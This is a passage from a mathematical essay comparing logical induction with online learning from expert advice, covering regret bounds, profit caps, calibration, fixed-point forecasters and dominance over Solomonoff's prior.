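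If 70 of the first 100 tosses are heads, betting the best constant fraction of his wealth, 40%, would turn the gambler's one dollar into about 3,745 dollars. He doesn't know this fraction in advance, but he is still sure to have at least 187 dollars, whatever the order of the tosses. His wealth grows quickly when he has a persistent advantage, even though he has no model of the coin.

To compete with a list of experts, the learner imagines one such gambler for each expert, who bets on that expert doing better than she does. She gives each expert a weight proportional to his starting weight times his gambler's current stake, or zero if the gambler is betting against him. With these weights, the gamblers as a group can't gain. An expert who kept beating her by a wide margin would make his gambler richer than this allows, so her regret to an expert with starting weight $\pi_i$ is at most of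 order $\sqrt{T(1+\ln(1/\pi_i))}$. The learner doesn't need to choose a learning rate, because the gamblers' stakes adjust with their wealth. Orabona lists later uses of coin betting, including training neural networks and deriving statistical bounds that hold at all times at once.

### The constant for LIA

For an arbitrary logical inductor, we know only that $C$ is finite. For LIA we can calculate it from two facts in the proof that LIA satisfies the criterion. MarketMaker never lets the combined firm get more than a dollar ahead, and the firm can lose at most 2 dollars on all the other traders. The firm holds trader $k$, with a budget of $b$ dollars, at weight $2^{-(k+b)}$. If $G$ is this trader's profit, then

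$$2^{-(k+b)}\,G-2\;\le\;1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad G\;\le\;3\cdot2^{k+b}.$$

Garrabrant and colleagues use these facts only to show that the profit is finite, and don't state the cap.

Suppose the trader that bets for some expert is tenth on LIA's list. A budget of one dollar is enough, because the trader risks less than a dollar. Its profit is at most $3\cdot2^{11}=6{,}144$ dollars, so its wealth never exceeds 6,145 dollars. The regret against the expert is then at most $4\ln6{,}145$, or about 35.

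This calculation starts from day 10, when the tenth trader enters the market. The nine days before that could add as much as 9. The calculation also assumes that he enters with one dollar. If he had kept imaginary accounts since day 1, he might arrive with an imaginary 20 dollars and place orders that one dollar would not cover.

We can also use the cap to limit how long a particular error lasts. Suppose the claims are always true, the expert always says 90%, and the price is stuck at 60 cents. The trader's wealth grows by 6% a day. After 150 days it would be about 6,250 dollars, which is over the cap, so the price can't stay there for more than 149 days. The exponential bettor grows faster and reaches the cap sooner:

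| Forecaster | Limit on the bettor's wealth, starting from one dollar | Bound on regret | Longest time at 60% against 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIA, tenth trader stakes half his wealth times $d$ | 6,145 | 35 | 149 days |
| LIA, tenth trader uses the exponential stakes | 6,145 | 4.4 | 27 days |
| Aggregating Algorithm, expert has weight $2^{-10}$ | 1,024 | 3.5 | 23 days |

Most of the difference between 35 and 3.5 therefore comes from the cautious stakes, which keep the proof short. With better stakes, LIA's bound is only 0.9 higher than the Aggregating Algorithm's. But the exponential strategy is somewhat more complicated to program and would probably come later on a list that puts short programs first.

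Delays of this length can arise only if other traders bet against the tenth trader. MarketMaker limits the firm to a small profit each day, and the limit halves daily. If nobody else bets on these claims, the price can stay at 60 cents for only four days after the tenth trader enters. On the fifth day, the firm's share of his possible profit would exceed the limit, and MarketMaker would have to raise the price.

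Kosoy's market has a similar cap. She observes that if the gamblers as a group can't make a net profit, each of them can make only a bounded profit. To put a number on this, let gambler $k$ have weight $\xi(k)$, and let his copy with budget $c$ have a further weight $\zeta(c)$. If his worth stays above $-b$ in the worst case up to day $m$, then up to that day his profit is at most

$$\frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{c}\xi(j)\,\zeta(c)\,c}{\xi(k)\sum_{c>b}\zeta(c)}.$$

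The numerator is the most that all the copies of all the gamblers could lose together. The denominator is the combined weight of the copies of gambler $k$ whose budgets are large enough never to limit his bets. With LIA's weights, $\xi(k)=2^{-k}$ and $\zeta(c)=2^{-c}$, the formula gives $2\cdot2^{k+b}$. The cap for LIA is 1.5 times this because MarketMaker finds only approximate prices and may let the firm gain up to a dollar.

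The inequality holds on every day $m$, much as a regret bound holds at every horizon. It bounds the cumulative loss from the forecaster's mistakes but doesn't limit when she makes them.

### What the order of the list costs

The tenth place is a favourable example. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the order of the traders open because LIA satisfies the criterion in any order, but the regret bound depends heavily on the order.

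If the list runs from short programs to long ones, a program of 20 bits, including its time limit, comes near place $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. LIA gives it a weight of about one in $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$, and the cap on its profit is a number with more than 315,000 digits. Taking the logarithm reduces this to a regret bound of about 2.9 million. Since squared loss is at most 1 a day, any forecasts would satisfy the bound for the first 2.9 million days, or about 8,000 years. If an expert correctly says 90%, the price could stay at 60 cents for more than 12 million days before his trader reached the cap.

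The proof that LIA satisfies the criterion doesn't require such small weights. Any positive weights that add up to at most 1 will do, and a trader with weight $v$ and budget $b$ then has a profit cap of $3\cdot2^b/v$. One alternative is the slowly falling weight $1/(k(k+1))$. Another is $2^{-\ell}$ for a program of $\ell$ bits, as in Solomonoff induction. For the 20-bit program and a budget of one dollar, the results are:

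| Weight | Cap on profit, in dollars | Bound $4\ln C$ | Bound $\tfrac12\ln C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-k}$, as in LIA | $3\cdot2^{1{,}048{,}577}$ | 2.9 million | 363,000 |
| $1/(k(k+1))$ | 6.6 trillion | 118 | 14.8 |
| $2^{-\ell}$ | 6.3 million | 63 | 7.8 |

A small change to the algorithm therefore turns a useless bound into one close to the Aggregating Algorithm's, which is 6.9 for an expert with weight $2^{-20}$. LIA's original weights halve with each place on the list, and the number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so adding one bit to a program roughly squares its already tiny weight.

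No choice of weights can make the cap independent of the program's length. Suppose an opponent always picks the answer that the forecaster considers less likely. After 20 days, some trader's program contains the string of 20 answers the opponent picked. Suppose this trader started with one dollar and each day bought two shares in the right answer for every dollar he owned, which he could afford because the shares cost at most 50 cents each. His wealth at least doubled every day, so he now has more than a million dollars. Any cap that covers all traders with 20 stored answers must be at least that large. Storing the answers takes about 20 bits, so a cap that doubles with each extra bit is about as good as we can hope for.

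Better weights don't shorten the wait before a trader enters the market, and for the 20-bit program that wait is more than a million days. Admitting all programs of up to $t$ bits on day $t$, as with the mixture of polynomial-time forecasters, would cut it to 19 days. The proof would still work, because the firm would have only finitely many traders on any day. But the number of traders could double daily, and MarketMaker would have to find prices for all their combined orders.

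## What bettors who see the prices add to a mixture of forecasters

The mixture of all polynomial-time forecasters already has an explicit regret bound, but logical induction adds traders whose orders can depend on today's price. A trader can bet on rules such as "whenever the price is near 70 cents, it is too high". Experts must state their forecasts before the mixture can average them, and an efficient expert generally can't follow such a rule because it would first have to work out the mixture's forecast, and the mixture doesn't run in polynomial time.

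The proof of the regret bound doesn't change if the experts see all the earlier forecasts. But today's forecast depends on the experts' own forecasts, so letting them react to it is circular. MarketMaker solves this problem by searching for a fixed point, and the same idea works for forecasters judged by regret.

### External, internal and swap regret

*External regret* compares a forecaster with experts who ignore her own choices. In *From External to Internal Regret*, Blum and Mansour (2007) explain that *internal regret* compares her with a version of herself who consistently replaces one choice with another. Their example is an investor who should have bought Microsoft every time he bought IBM. *Swap regret* allows several such replacements at once.

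Suppose a forecaster uses only two forecasts over 200 days:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Squared loss | Best replacement | Loss with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 50 | 29 | 50% | 25 |
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 9 |

Her total loss is 39. The best constant forecast, 30%, has a loss of 42, so her external regret against the constants is −3. But her loss would have been 4 lower if she had said 50% whenever she said 70%, and another 1 lower if she had also said 10% whenever she said 20%. Her internal regret is therefore 4 and her swap regret is 5.

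Under squared loss, swap regret has a simple formula. If she forecast $\alpha$ on $n_\alpha$ days, and a fraction $\bar y_\alpha$ of those days were rainy, it is

$$\sum_\alpha n_\alpha(\alpha-\bar y_\alpha)^2.$$

This is zero exactly when she is *calibrated*, meaning that it rains on 70% of the days when she says 70%, and likewise for her other forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues list calibration among the desirable properties for a reasoner about mathematics.

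The same kind of comparison can expose inconsistencies. Suppose the forecaster prices a sentence at 50 cents and its negation at 45. A correction rule adds 2.5 cents to each price so that they sum to a dollar. In general, if the two prices sum to $1-g$ dollars, adding $g/2$ to each lowers the total squared loss on the two sentences by $g^2/2$, whichever of them is true. Like the trader who buys both sentences, the rule doesn't depend on an estimate of which one is true. It would be useless as an ordinary expert because it can't produce a forecast until the forecaster has set her prices.

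### The bias-detecting learner

Soon after the logical induction paper appeared, its co-author Jessica Taylor suggested using fixed points in prediction with expert advice. The blog post *Online Learning 1* describes her idea. Each expert is a continuous map $F_i$ that takes the learner's forecast $x$ and returns a corrected forecast $F_i(x)$. The forecast can be a single probability or a list of probabilities, as long as the possible forecasts form a closed, bounded and convex set.

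The learner gives expert $i$ a weight $w_{t,i}$ on day $t$, with the weights adding up to 1. She then looks for a forecast that the experts would leave unchanged on average:

$$x_t=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_{t,i}\,F_i(x_t).$$

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that one exists.

For example, suppose one expert always recommends moving the forecast of rain halfway to 90%, and another always recommends cutting it by a fifth. With equal weights, the learner's forecast is 64.3%. The first expert would raise this to 77.1% and the second would lower it to 51.4%, and the average of the two is 64.3%. If it rains, the first expert gains weight. Once that expert has 60% of the total weight, the forecast is 71%.

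If every expert ignores the learner's forecast and returns a fixed number, the equation reduces to the ordinary weighted average, so prediction with expert advice is a special case. The equation also describes a market in which each expert orders $F_i(x)-x$ shares and the weighted orders sum to zero.

After the answer arrives, the learner updates the weights by the *exponentiated gradient* method, a relative of multiplicative weights. If $f_t$ is the day's loss function, let $z_{t,i}$ be the rate at which $f_t\big(\sum_jw_jF_j(x_t)\big)$ rises with the weight $w_i$. The method multiplies $w_{t,i}$ by $e^{-\eta z_{t,i}}$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose that $f_t$ is convex and that no $z_{t,i}$ is larger than $L$ in size. With equal starting weights and $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln N/T}/L$, standard theory gives, for every expert $k$,

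$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t\Big(\sum_iw_{t,i}F_i(x_t)\Big)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t\big(F_k(x_t)\big)\;\le\;L\sqrt{2T\ln N}.$$

By itself, this inequality isn't about the learner's forecasts. Its first sum is the loss of the experts' average *correction* of her forecasts. Announcing the corrected forecast instead wouldn't help, since the experts would then want to correct that one too. At a fixed point, however, the average correction equals $x_t$, so the first sum is her own loss. The inequality becomes

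$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(x_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t\big(F_k(x_t)\big)\;\le\;L\sqrt{2T\ln N}.$$

No expert's corrections would have reduced her loss by more than the right-hand side. For a single probability under squared loss, $L=2$. With sixteen experts and 10,000 days, the bound is 471, or 0.047 a day.

The experts' maps must be continuous, so the rule "say 50% instead of 70%" needs smoothing. A suitable expert lowers a forecast of exactly 70% by 20 points, lowers nearby forecasts by less, and leaves forecasts below 65% or above 75% unchanged. Traders in logical induction must smooth their orders for the same reason.

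### The linear case

A commenter on *Online Learning 1* points out that Blum and Mansour had used a very similar idea for linear maps, whose fixed points are easy to find. Their learner chooses among $N$ actions at random and wants to keep her swap regret low. She runs $N$ copies of an ordinary expert algorithm, one for each action. Copy $i$ is responsible for the occasions on which she would choose action $i$, and proposes probabilities $q_{i,j}$ for what to do instead. The learner picks her own probabilities $p$ so that

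$$p_j=\sum_ip_i\,q_{i,j}\quad\text{for every action }j.$$

Suppose she travels by bus or by bike. The copy for the bus proposes the bus with probability 70%, and the copy for the bike proposes the bus with probability 10%. She should then take the bus 25% of the time, because $0.25\times0.7+0.75\times0.1=0.25$. With more actions she must solve a system of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly.

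When the losses arrive, the learner multiplies them by $p_i$ and passes the result to copy $i$. Because of the fixed-point equation, the copies' losses add up to the learner's own loss. Each copy has low external regret, so the learner cannot gain much by replacing any action with another, and Blum and Mansour obtain swap regret of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$. They also prove that an opponent who sees the learner's past random choices can force swap regret of order at least $\sqrt{TN}$ over a wide range of horizons.

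Their method also covers an arbitrary list of $K$ modification rules, with regret of order $\sqrt{TN\log K}$. Khot and Ponnuswami, in *Minimizing Wide Range Regret with Time Selection Functions*, improve this to $\sqrt{T\log K}$. The bound therefore grows slowly with the number of rules. A forecaster who rounds to multiples of 5% has 21 possible forecasts and $21^{21}$ ways of swapping them, but the bound for all of these swaps is only about 4.6 times the bound for the 21 constants.

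### The cost of finding fixed points

For a single probability, finding a fixed point is easy even if the maps aren't linear. If the experts would on average raise a forecast of 50%, there is a fixed point above 50%, and if they would lower it, there is one below. The learner can repeat this test, halving the interval each time, and after twenty steps she knows a fixed point to within a millionth.

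This doesn't work for many claims at once, when the correction to one forecast can depend on all the others. Another commenter on the post notes that finding even an approximate fixed point is then PPAD-hard in general. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, by arguments like the proof of Brouwer's theorem. A polynomial-time method for any PPAD-hard problem would give one for every problem in the class, but nobody knows of such a method.

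A better learning algorithm can't avoid this difficulty. Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale observed in 2007 that keeping this kind of regret low is computationally equivalent to finding approximate fixed points. To see why low regret requires a fixed point under squared loss, suppose there is only one expert, $F$, and we draw each day's answers at random with the probabilities $F(x_t)$. The expert's corrected forecasts are then the true probabilities, so the learner's expected regret grows each day by the squared distance between $x_t$ and $F(x_t)$. If her expected regret averages 0.0001 a day, her forecast must be within about 0.01 of its correction on some day. Running her algorithm would therefore find an approximate fixed point of $F$.

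Learners who randomize can sometimes avoid the problem. In *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024) study players who compare their strategies with modified versions of them. If a player must choose a single point in a cube of strategies, keeping regret low is PPAD-hard even when the modifications are only quadratic. If she can choose a probability distribution over strategies, she needs only a *fixed point in expectation*, a distribution that the modification leaves unchanged on average. To approximate one, she applies the modification $m$ times and picks one of the points along the way at random. The successive changes add up to the difference between the last point and the first, so the average change is of order $1/m$.

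The trader who orders $1-2p^2$ shares at price $p$ can profit from a forecaster who randomizes. Repeated adjustment sends the price back and forth between zero and a dollar, so a forecaster who tosses a coin between the two has a fixed point in expectation, where the trader's orders average to zero. This is good enough in games, where expected payoffs are linear in the strategy. But a trader who sees the result of the toss can buy a share for nothing or sell one for a dollar, which makes him 50 cents on average whether the sentence is true or false.

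A commenter on the post suggests that randomization could still give a faster kind of logical inductor with a weaker guarantee, but doesn't work out the details.

### Better bounds for one claim a day

Under squared loss, a learner who forecasts one yes/no claim a day can guarantee much lower regret than $L\sqrt{2T\ln N}$. In their tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, Perdomo and Recht (2025) return to the forecaster who keeps the total capital of a set of imaginary bettors from growing. Her regret against each of $N$ experts is therefore at most $\tfrac12\ln N$. They find her forecasts by binary search.

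They add that the bound still holds if the experts see her forecast and revise theirs in response. Vovk called such experts "second-guessing". The supermartingale inequality behind the bound holds for every pair of forecasts $p$ and $q$, even if $q$ depends on $p$. The binary search also still works, provided the revisions are continuous.

With sixteen second-guessing experts, the bound is 1.39 for any number of days, while the bias-detecting learner's bound is 471 after 10,000 days. The exponentiated gradient method replaces the loss with a linear approximation, so it doesn't benefit from the curvature of squared loss.

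Suppose one of the sixteen experts applies the smoothed correction from 70% to 50%, and the forecaster makes no other forecasts between 65% and 75%. If it rains on half of the days when she says 70%, each of those days adds 0.04 to her regret on average, so she can say 70% on at most 34 days. Under the bound of 471, she could make this mistake on all 10,000 days.

The list of second-guessing experts can also be infinite. It can include every polynomial-time program that writes down a continuous correction formula each day, with the same entry days and weights as in the mixture of polynomial-time forecasters. The forecaster's regret against the thousandth program, counted from the day that program joins, is at most 6.9.

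So when the forecaster gets one claim a day and learns the answer promptly, the sceptic can have an explicit bound that covers experts who react to the forecast. The forecaster then has to solve for a forecast, as MarketMaker does, rather than simply mix the experts' forecasts.

### How quickly a forecaster can become calibrated

A finite list of corrections doesn't guarantee calibration, which requires that it rain on about 60% of the days when the forecaster says 60%, and likewise for every other forecast she uses. No deterministic forecaster can achieve this against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the weather. The opponent chooses a dry day whenever she says 50% or more and a rainy day otherwise, so it never rains on the days when she says 60%.

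She can defend herself by hovering around 50%, saying 49.9% on some days and 50.1% on others. She still isn't calibrated, but only someone who treats these two forecasts very differently would notice. *Smooth calibration* therefore uses only tests that vary gradually with the forecast. The error after $T$ days is

$$\sup_f\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(p_t)(y_t-p_t)\Big|,$$

where $f$ runs over the functions with values between 0 and 1 that never change faster than the forecast itself.

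A trader who buys $f(p_t)$ shares at price $p_t$ makes a profit of $f(p_t)(y_t-p_t)$, so the smooth calibration error is also the most that any trader of this type could have won or lost.

Perdomo and Recht use Vovk's method to keep this error of order $\sqrt T$. For each possible forecast $p$, the forecaster adds up her past errors $y_s-p_s$, giving more weight to days when her forecast was close to $p$. If the total is positive, her forecasts near $p$ have been too low and she should move up, and if it is negative, she should move down. She chooses a forecast at which the total is zero, or 0% or 100% if there is none. The tutorial states the bound as $\sqrt{2T}$, though the constants in its proof give the slightly larger $\sqrt{8T/3}$, which is 163 after 10,000 days. These traders never hold more than one new share a day, so their average profit is at most about 1.6 cents a day.

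A forecaster who wants ordinary calibration can round these forecasts at random to a grid. On a grid with steps of 5%, she would round 89% to 90% with probability 0.8 and to 85% with probability 0.2, which keeps the average at 89%. The opponent must choose the weather before seeing which way she rounds. With about $T^{1/3}$ grid points, the calibration error at each point is of order $T^{2/3}$, which Perdomo and Recht describe as typical of sequential calibration algorithms. The error per day falls like $T^{-1/3}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove calibration properties for logical inductors only in the limit, without such a rate.

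Perdomo and Recht warn against reading too much into such guarantees. Their simplest algorithm is designed only to make the average forecast match the average outcome. It ends up forecasting whatever happened the day before, 100% after rain and 0% after a dry day. Over any period, the sum of its forecasts differs from the number of rainy days by at most 1. But if rainy and dry days alternate, its forecasts are completely wrong every day from the second or third day on.

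A calibration test would detect this failure but can miss others. On the alternating sequence, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated but never learns the pattern. A forecaster therefore also needs low regret against experts who might find the pattern. Defensive forecasting can achieve both by adding the corresponding tests together, and the bounds still grow like $\sqrt T$.

### Many claims at once

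The bias-detecting learner can handle several claims a day if she can find the fixed points. Suppose she prices a new sentence and its negation every day and learns the answer before the next day. She has sixteen experts, one of whom adds half of any shortfall from $1 to each of the two prices. Then $L=4$, and her regret after $T$ days is at most $9.42\sqrt T$. A shortfall of 20 cents adds 0.02 to her regret each day, so it can't occur on every day of a run longer than about 222,000 days.

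This limit is explicit but weak, and it depends on learning the answers, because the learner adjusts her weights only after seeing the day's losses. The trader who buys both a sentence and its negation needs no answers, so a logical inductor has to close such gaps even between sentences that are never proved or disproved.

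## Whether logical induction inherits Solomonoff's dominance

If the axioms imply nothing about a sequence of bits, a logical inductor still assigns a probability each day to every claim about those bits, and these probabilities converge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting probabilities dominate Solomonoff's universal semimeasure $M$. The theorem doesn't extend to the probabilities on any particular day.

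### Sentences that never settle

Let $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)$ be the limit of the prices of $\phi$. The weakest relevant result in *Logical Induction* is *non-dogmatism*. If the axioms don't disprove $\phi$, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)>0$, and if they don't prove $\phi$, then $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)<1$.

Suppose the price of a sentence that is never disproved fell towards zero. A trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price first drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. He would spend less than a dollar in total but accumulate shares without limit. There is always a plausible world where the sentence is true and each share is worth a dollar, so he would exploit the market even if his shares never paid out.

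ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has infinitely many axioms. If a forecaster gave each of them an independent probability of 50%, the first ten would have a joint probability of 1/1,024, and all of them together would have probability zero. *Uniform non-dogmatism* rules this out. If a program can list the sentences $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$, and they are jointly consistent with the forecaster's axioms, then there is some $\varepsilon>0$ such that every $\phi_n$ has limiting probability $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi_n)\ge\varepsilon$. Suppose the forecaster starts with pure logic, and $\phi_n$ is the conjunction of the first $n$ axioms of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the same $\varepsilon$ bounds the probability of every conjunction from below, so the forecaster in the limit gives positive probability to all the axioms holding at once.

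The *Occam bound* relates the probability of a sentence to its complexity. Let $\kappa(\phi)$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of the sentence itself, the length of the shortest program that prints it. There is a constant $C>0$ such that, for every sentence the axioms don't disprove,

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)\;\ge\;C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)},$$

and for every sentence they don't prove, $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\phi)\le1-C\,2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$.

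The proof uses a numbered family of traders. Trader $k$ buys up to $k+1$ shares in any sentence $\phi$ whose price is below $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}/(k+1)$. It can't compute $\kappa(\phi)$, but it can search for ever shorter programs that output $\phi$ and buy once it finds one short enough. It spends at most $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$ dollars on each sentence, so at most one dollar in total. If no constant $C$ worked, every trader $k$ would eventually hold $k+1$ shares in some sentence that is never disproved, and would then be worth at least $k$ dollars in some plausible world.

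Each of these traders might not exploit the market alone, but a trader that runs many of them at once can. It gives trader number $4^j$ a weight of $2^{-j}$, for $j=1,2,3,\dots$ Its total risk is at most one dollar, and for every $j$ its net worth is at least $2^j-1$ dollars in some plausible world.

### Bits about which the axioms say nothing

To compare a logical inductor with $M$, Garrabrant and colleagues add new symbols $b_1,b_2,\dots$ to the language. Each is a yes/no claim that the axioms never mention. The string 01101 then corresponds to the sentence "not $b_1$, and $b_2$, and $b_3$, and not $b_4$, and $b_5$", and $\mathbb{P}_\infty(01101)$ is the limiting probability of that sentence. Because limiting probabilities are coherent, $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma0)+\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma1)=\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)$ for every string $\sigma$, so they form a measure. The theorem is that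 for some constant $C>0$ and every finite string,

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)\;\ge\;C\,M(\sigma).$$

Dominating $M$ is a stronger property than satisfying the Occam bound. For a string of $n$ ones, the Occam bound depends on the number of bits needed to describe $n$. For a typical $n$ near a million, that is at least about 20 bits, which lowers the bound by a factor of a million or more. But $M$ gives every string of ones, however long, at least some fixed positive probability, and so does any measure that dominates $M$.

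The proof again uses traders with one dollar each. Trader $k$ uses lower estimates of $M$ to buy shares in a string when their price is less than $1/(2(k+1))$ of the probability $M$ gives the string. Trader 499, for example, buys at less than a thousandth of that probability. If $M$ described the real chances, every dollar it spent would return more than 1,000 dollars on average.

Only one string of each length can occur, so most of his purchases may contradict one another. But an average can't exceed the maximum, so on some string his purchases together pay at least the average. If $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ failed to dominate $M$, he would keep finding underpriced shares until his average payout reached 500 dollars. He would therefore be worth at least 499 dollars in some world, which stays plausible because the axioms don't constrain the bits. Combining the traders as before gives one who exploits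 the market.

### Why $M$ does not dominate the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the dominance is strict. For every constant $C$, however large, some string satisfies $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)>C\,M(\sigma)$.

We can number all computer programs and use program $i$ to constrain the bit $b_i$. If program $i$ stops and outputs 1, $b_i$ must be true. If it stops and outputs 0, $b_i$ must be false. Otherwise $b_i$ can be either. These requirements never conflict, and a computer can list them by running all the programs in parallel. Uniform non-dogmatism therefore implies that $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ gives a positive probability to the set of sequences that obey them all.

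No program can generate an obedient sequence. If one could, another program could look up its own number $i$, compute bit $i$ of the sequence and output the opposite. The rule would then require bit $i$ to differ from itself.

$M$ therefore gives the obedient sequences a total probability of zero. Suppose instead that it gave them 10%. At some length, the beginnings of obedient sequences have a total probability of at most 12%, and we can write this finite list of beginnings into a program. To choose bit $n$, the program improves its lower estimates of $M$ on longer strings that continue these beginnings, until the estimates total at least 8%. It then picks whichever value of bit $n$ has the larger share of that total. If that value broke the rule, at least 4% would belong to disobedient strings, leaving at most 8% for the obedient sequences, less than the 10% we assumed. The program's choices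 would therefore always obey the rule, which is impossible because no program can generate an obedient sequence.

As the strings get longer, the total probability $M$ assigns to obedient beginnings approaches zero, while the total $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ assigns to them stays above some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $M$'s total has fallen to a billionth, at least one of these strings is more than ten million times as probable under $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ as under $M$.

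Defining a single uncomputable sequence, such as the one that records which programs eventually stop, isn't enough for a simpler proof. One sentence can define the sequence if the language has a suitable new symbol, and that sentence has a positive limiting probability. But if a program runs forever and the axioms can't prove it, some consistent worlds will treat the program as stopping. The probability is therefore spread over many sequences, and the argument doesn't show that the true one gets a positive share. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior*, which uses a similar argument for another logic-based way of assigning probabilities, notes that a set can have positive probability even if none of its members does.

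The same contrast holds for complete theories of arithmetic. If we number the sentences of arithmetic, an infinite bit sequence can represent a theory, with bit $n$ recording whether sentence $n$ is true. $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ gives positive total probability to the sequences that are consistent and agree with the Peano axioms, while $M$ gives them zero. According to *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes* (2014), no program can produce such a sequence, even with an unlimited supply of random bits. These sequences form a *deep* class. According to *Dimensionality and randomness* (2024), this means that the probability of producing the first $n$ bits of a member is below a computable bound that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and the same holds for $M$.

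This defeats the simple plan of reasoning about mathematics with Solomonoff induction by numbering the sentences and conditioning $M$ on more axioms of arithmetic each day. The probability of all the axioms so far tends to zero, so each conditional probability becomes a ratio of two numbers that tend to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that this ratio may not be well behaved.

Strict dominance also implies that no program can approximate $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ from below. If one could, $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ would belong to Levin's class of semimeasures, and $M$ would dominate it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, classify several versions of Solomonoff's prior by how far they are from being computable. $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ can be computed only as the limit of the daily prices.

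### The limit and the prices on day $n$

The prices on a given day can be very different from their limits. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if we set every price on day 23 of a logical inductor to zero, it is still a logical inductor. More generally, changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether the logical induction criterion holds.

LIA's own prices don't dominate $M$ on any day. Only finitely many sentences have a price above zero, whereas $M$ gives every string a positive probability. Filling in the missing prices differently wouldn't help, because, as Sterkenburg notes, the diagonal argument shows that no computable measure dominates all the others.

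A forecaster who knew the limiting prices and posted them every day would fail the logical induction criterion. Roughly, a trader could put a dollar on one string and keep moving his money to the less likely of its two continuations. If the prices are fair and never change, his wealth at least doubles with each step in the worlds where the string continues that way, and he never risks more than the dollar. Making the trader run efficiently, with trades that vary continuously with prices, takes more care. A logical inductor's prices would respond to such a strategy.

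The theorem also doesn't specify the constant $C$, and no constant works for all logical inductors. For any finite list of strings, we can find a logical inductor whose limiting probabilities are as close as we like to any coherent probabilities. For instance, an inductor could give the string 1 a probability of less than a billionth. The choice of inductor therefore matters in much the same way as the choice of reference machine in Solomonoff induction.

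For LIA, we could derive a constant from the cap on each trader's profit. But with LIA's original weights, the constant would be as useless as the regret bound if the trader used in the proof were far down the list of traders.

### Conditioning the limit, or watching the bits arrive

There are two ways to use logical induction to predict a sequence of bits. The first is to take $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ as a finished probability distribution and condition it on the bits observed so far. After a string $\sigma$, the forecast of a 1 is $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma1)/\mathbb{P}_\infty(\sigma)$. Dominance gives this forecaster a bound in logarithmic loss against every computable measure $\mu$, at every horizon:

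$$R_T\;\le\;K(\mu)\ln2+\ln(1/C).$$

If $C$ were 1/1000, the limit's regret against a 100-bit expert would be at most 76.2, compared with 69.3 for $M$. On strings that begin a consistent theory of arithmetic, the limit can beat $M$ by any margin, but nobody can compute these forecasts exactly.

The second use is to run the inductor while the bits arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest reserving some basic sentences for the bits of a webcam image and others for mathematics, so that one inductor learns about both. The deductive process then outputs the observed bits along with the theorems.

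The dominance theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires that the process never settle the bits. Once the process has published the first five bits as 01101, the price of that string converges to a dollar and the price of every other five-bit string converges to zero. $M$ still gives the other strings a positive probability, so the limiting prices don't dominate $M$. The limiting prices just match the published bits, so the useful forecasts are the prices just before each bit arrives.

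LIA can compute those forecasts, so the diagonal argument applies to them. If each bit is the opposite of what LIA considers more likely, LIA's logarithmic loss grows without limit while $M$'s does not. The logical induction criterion allows this failure because the program that generates the bits has to run LIA and is therefore too slow to be an efficient trader.

A theorem on conditional probabilities connects the two uses. If an efficient program generates the bits and we condition each day's prices on the bits up to that day, the resulting prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus the bits. This holds even though early conditional prices can be absurd. Before the inductor has learned how "and" works, it might price $\psi$ at 1 cent and "$\phi$ and $\psi$" at 12 cents, so the probability of $\phi$ given $\psi$ would be 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios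 at 100%.

Running the inductor live eventually stops a kind of repeated mistake that dominance alone allows. Suppose every second bit is a 1 and the rest are coin tosses. An expert knows all the tosses in advance but, once every hundred bits, gives a 90% probability to a 0 where a 1 is certain. A half-and-half mixture of this expert and the normalized version of $M$ dominates $M$. Over every hundred bits, the expert gains about 34.7 nats of log score on $M$ by knowing the tosses and loses only 2.3 through the bad forecast. The expert soon has almost all the weight, so the mixture repeats the mistake forever.

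*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary $M$ can itself fail to learn a simple pattern of this partial kind, though its normalized version learns every computable pattern of this kind. In a live market, a trader can bet on every second bit and ignore the tosses. If the price of a bit that was certain to be 1 kept falling below 90 cents, the trader would exploit the market, whatever the other traders knew about the tosses.

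### Computability is not the real difference

Summaries often contrast Solomonoff's uncomputable method with the computable LIA. Kosoy objected to this in an online discussion, pointing out that Solomonoff induction becomes computable if we limit the resources of its programs, and that logical induction has uncomputable versions in which the traders have no such limits. The time limit is a separate choice from the method:

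| Rivals | Average the forecasters | Set prices against bettors |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time programs | Mixture with step limits: computable | LIA: computable |
| Computable programs without a time limit | $M$: uncomputable | LIA's construction without step limits: uncomputable |

Removing the time limit wouldn't make logical induction trivial. The traders would still be computable, so none of them could always determine whether a claim will ever be proved. Even if a trader had access to every answer, the prices wouldn't have to be right immediately, because the criterion allows a trader to make a limited profit.

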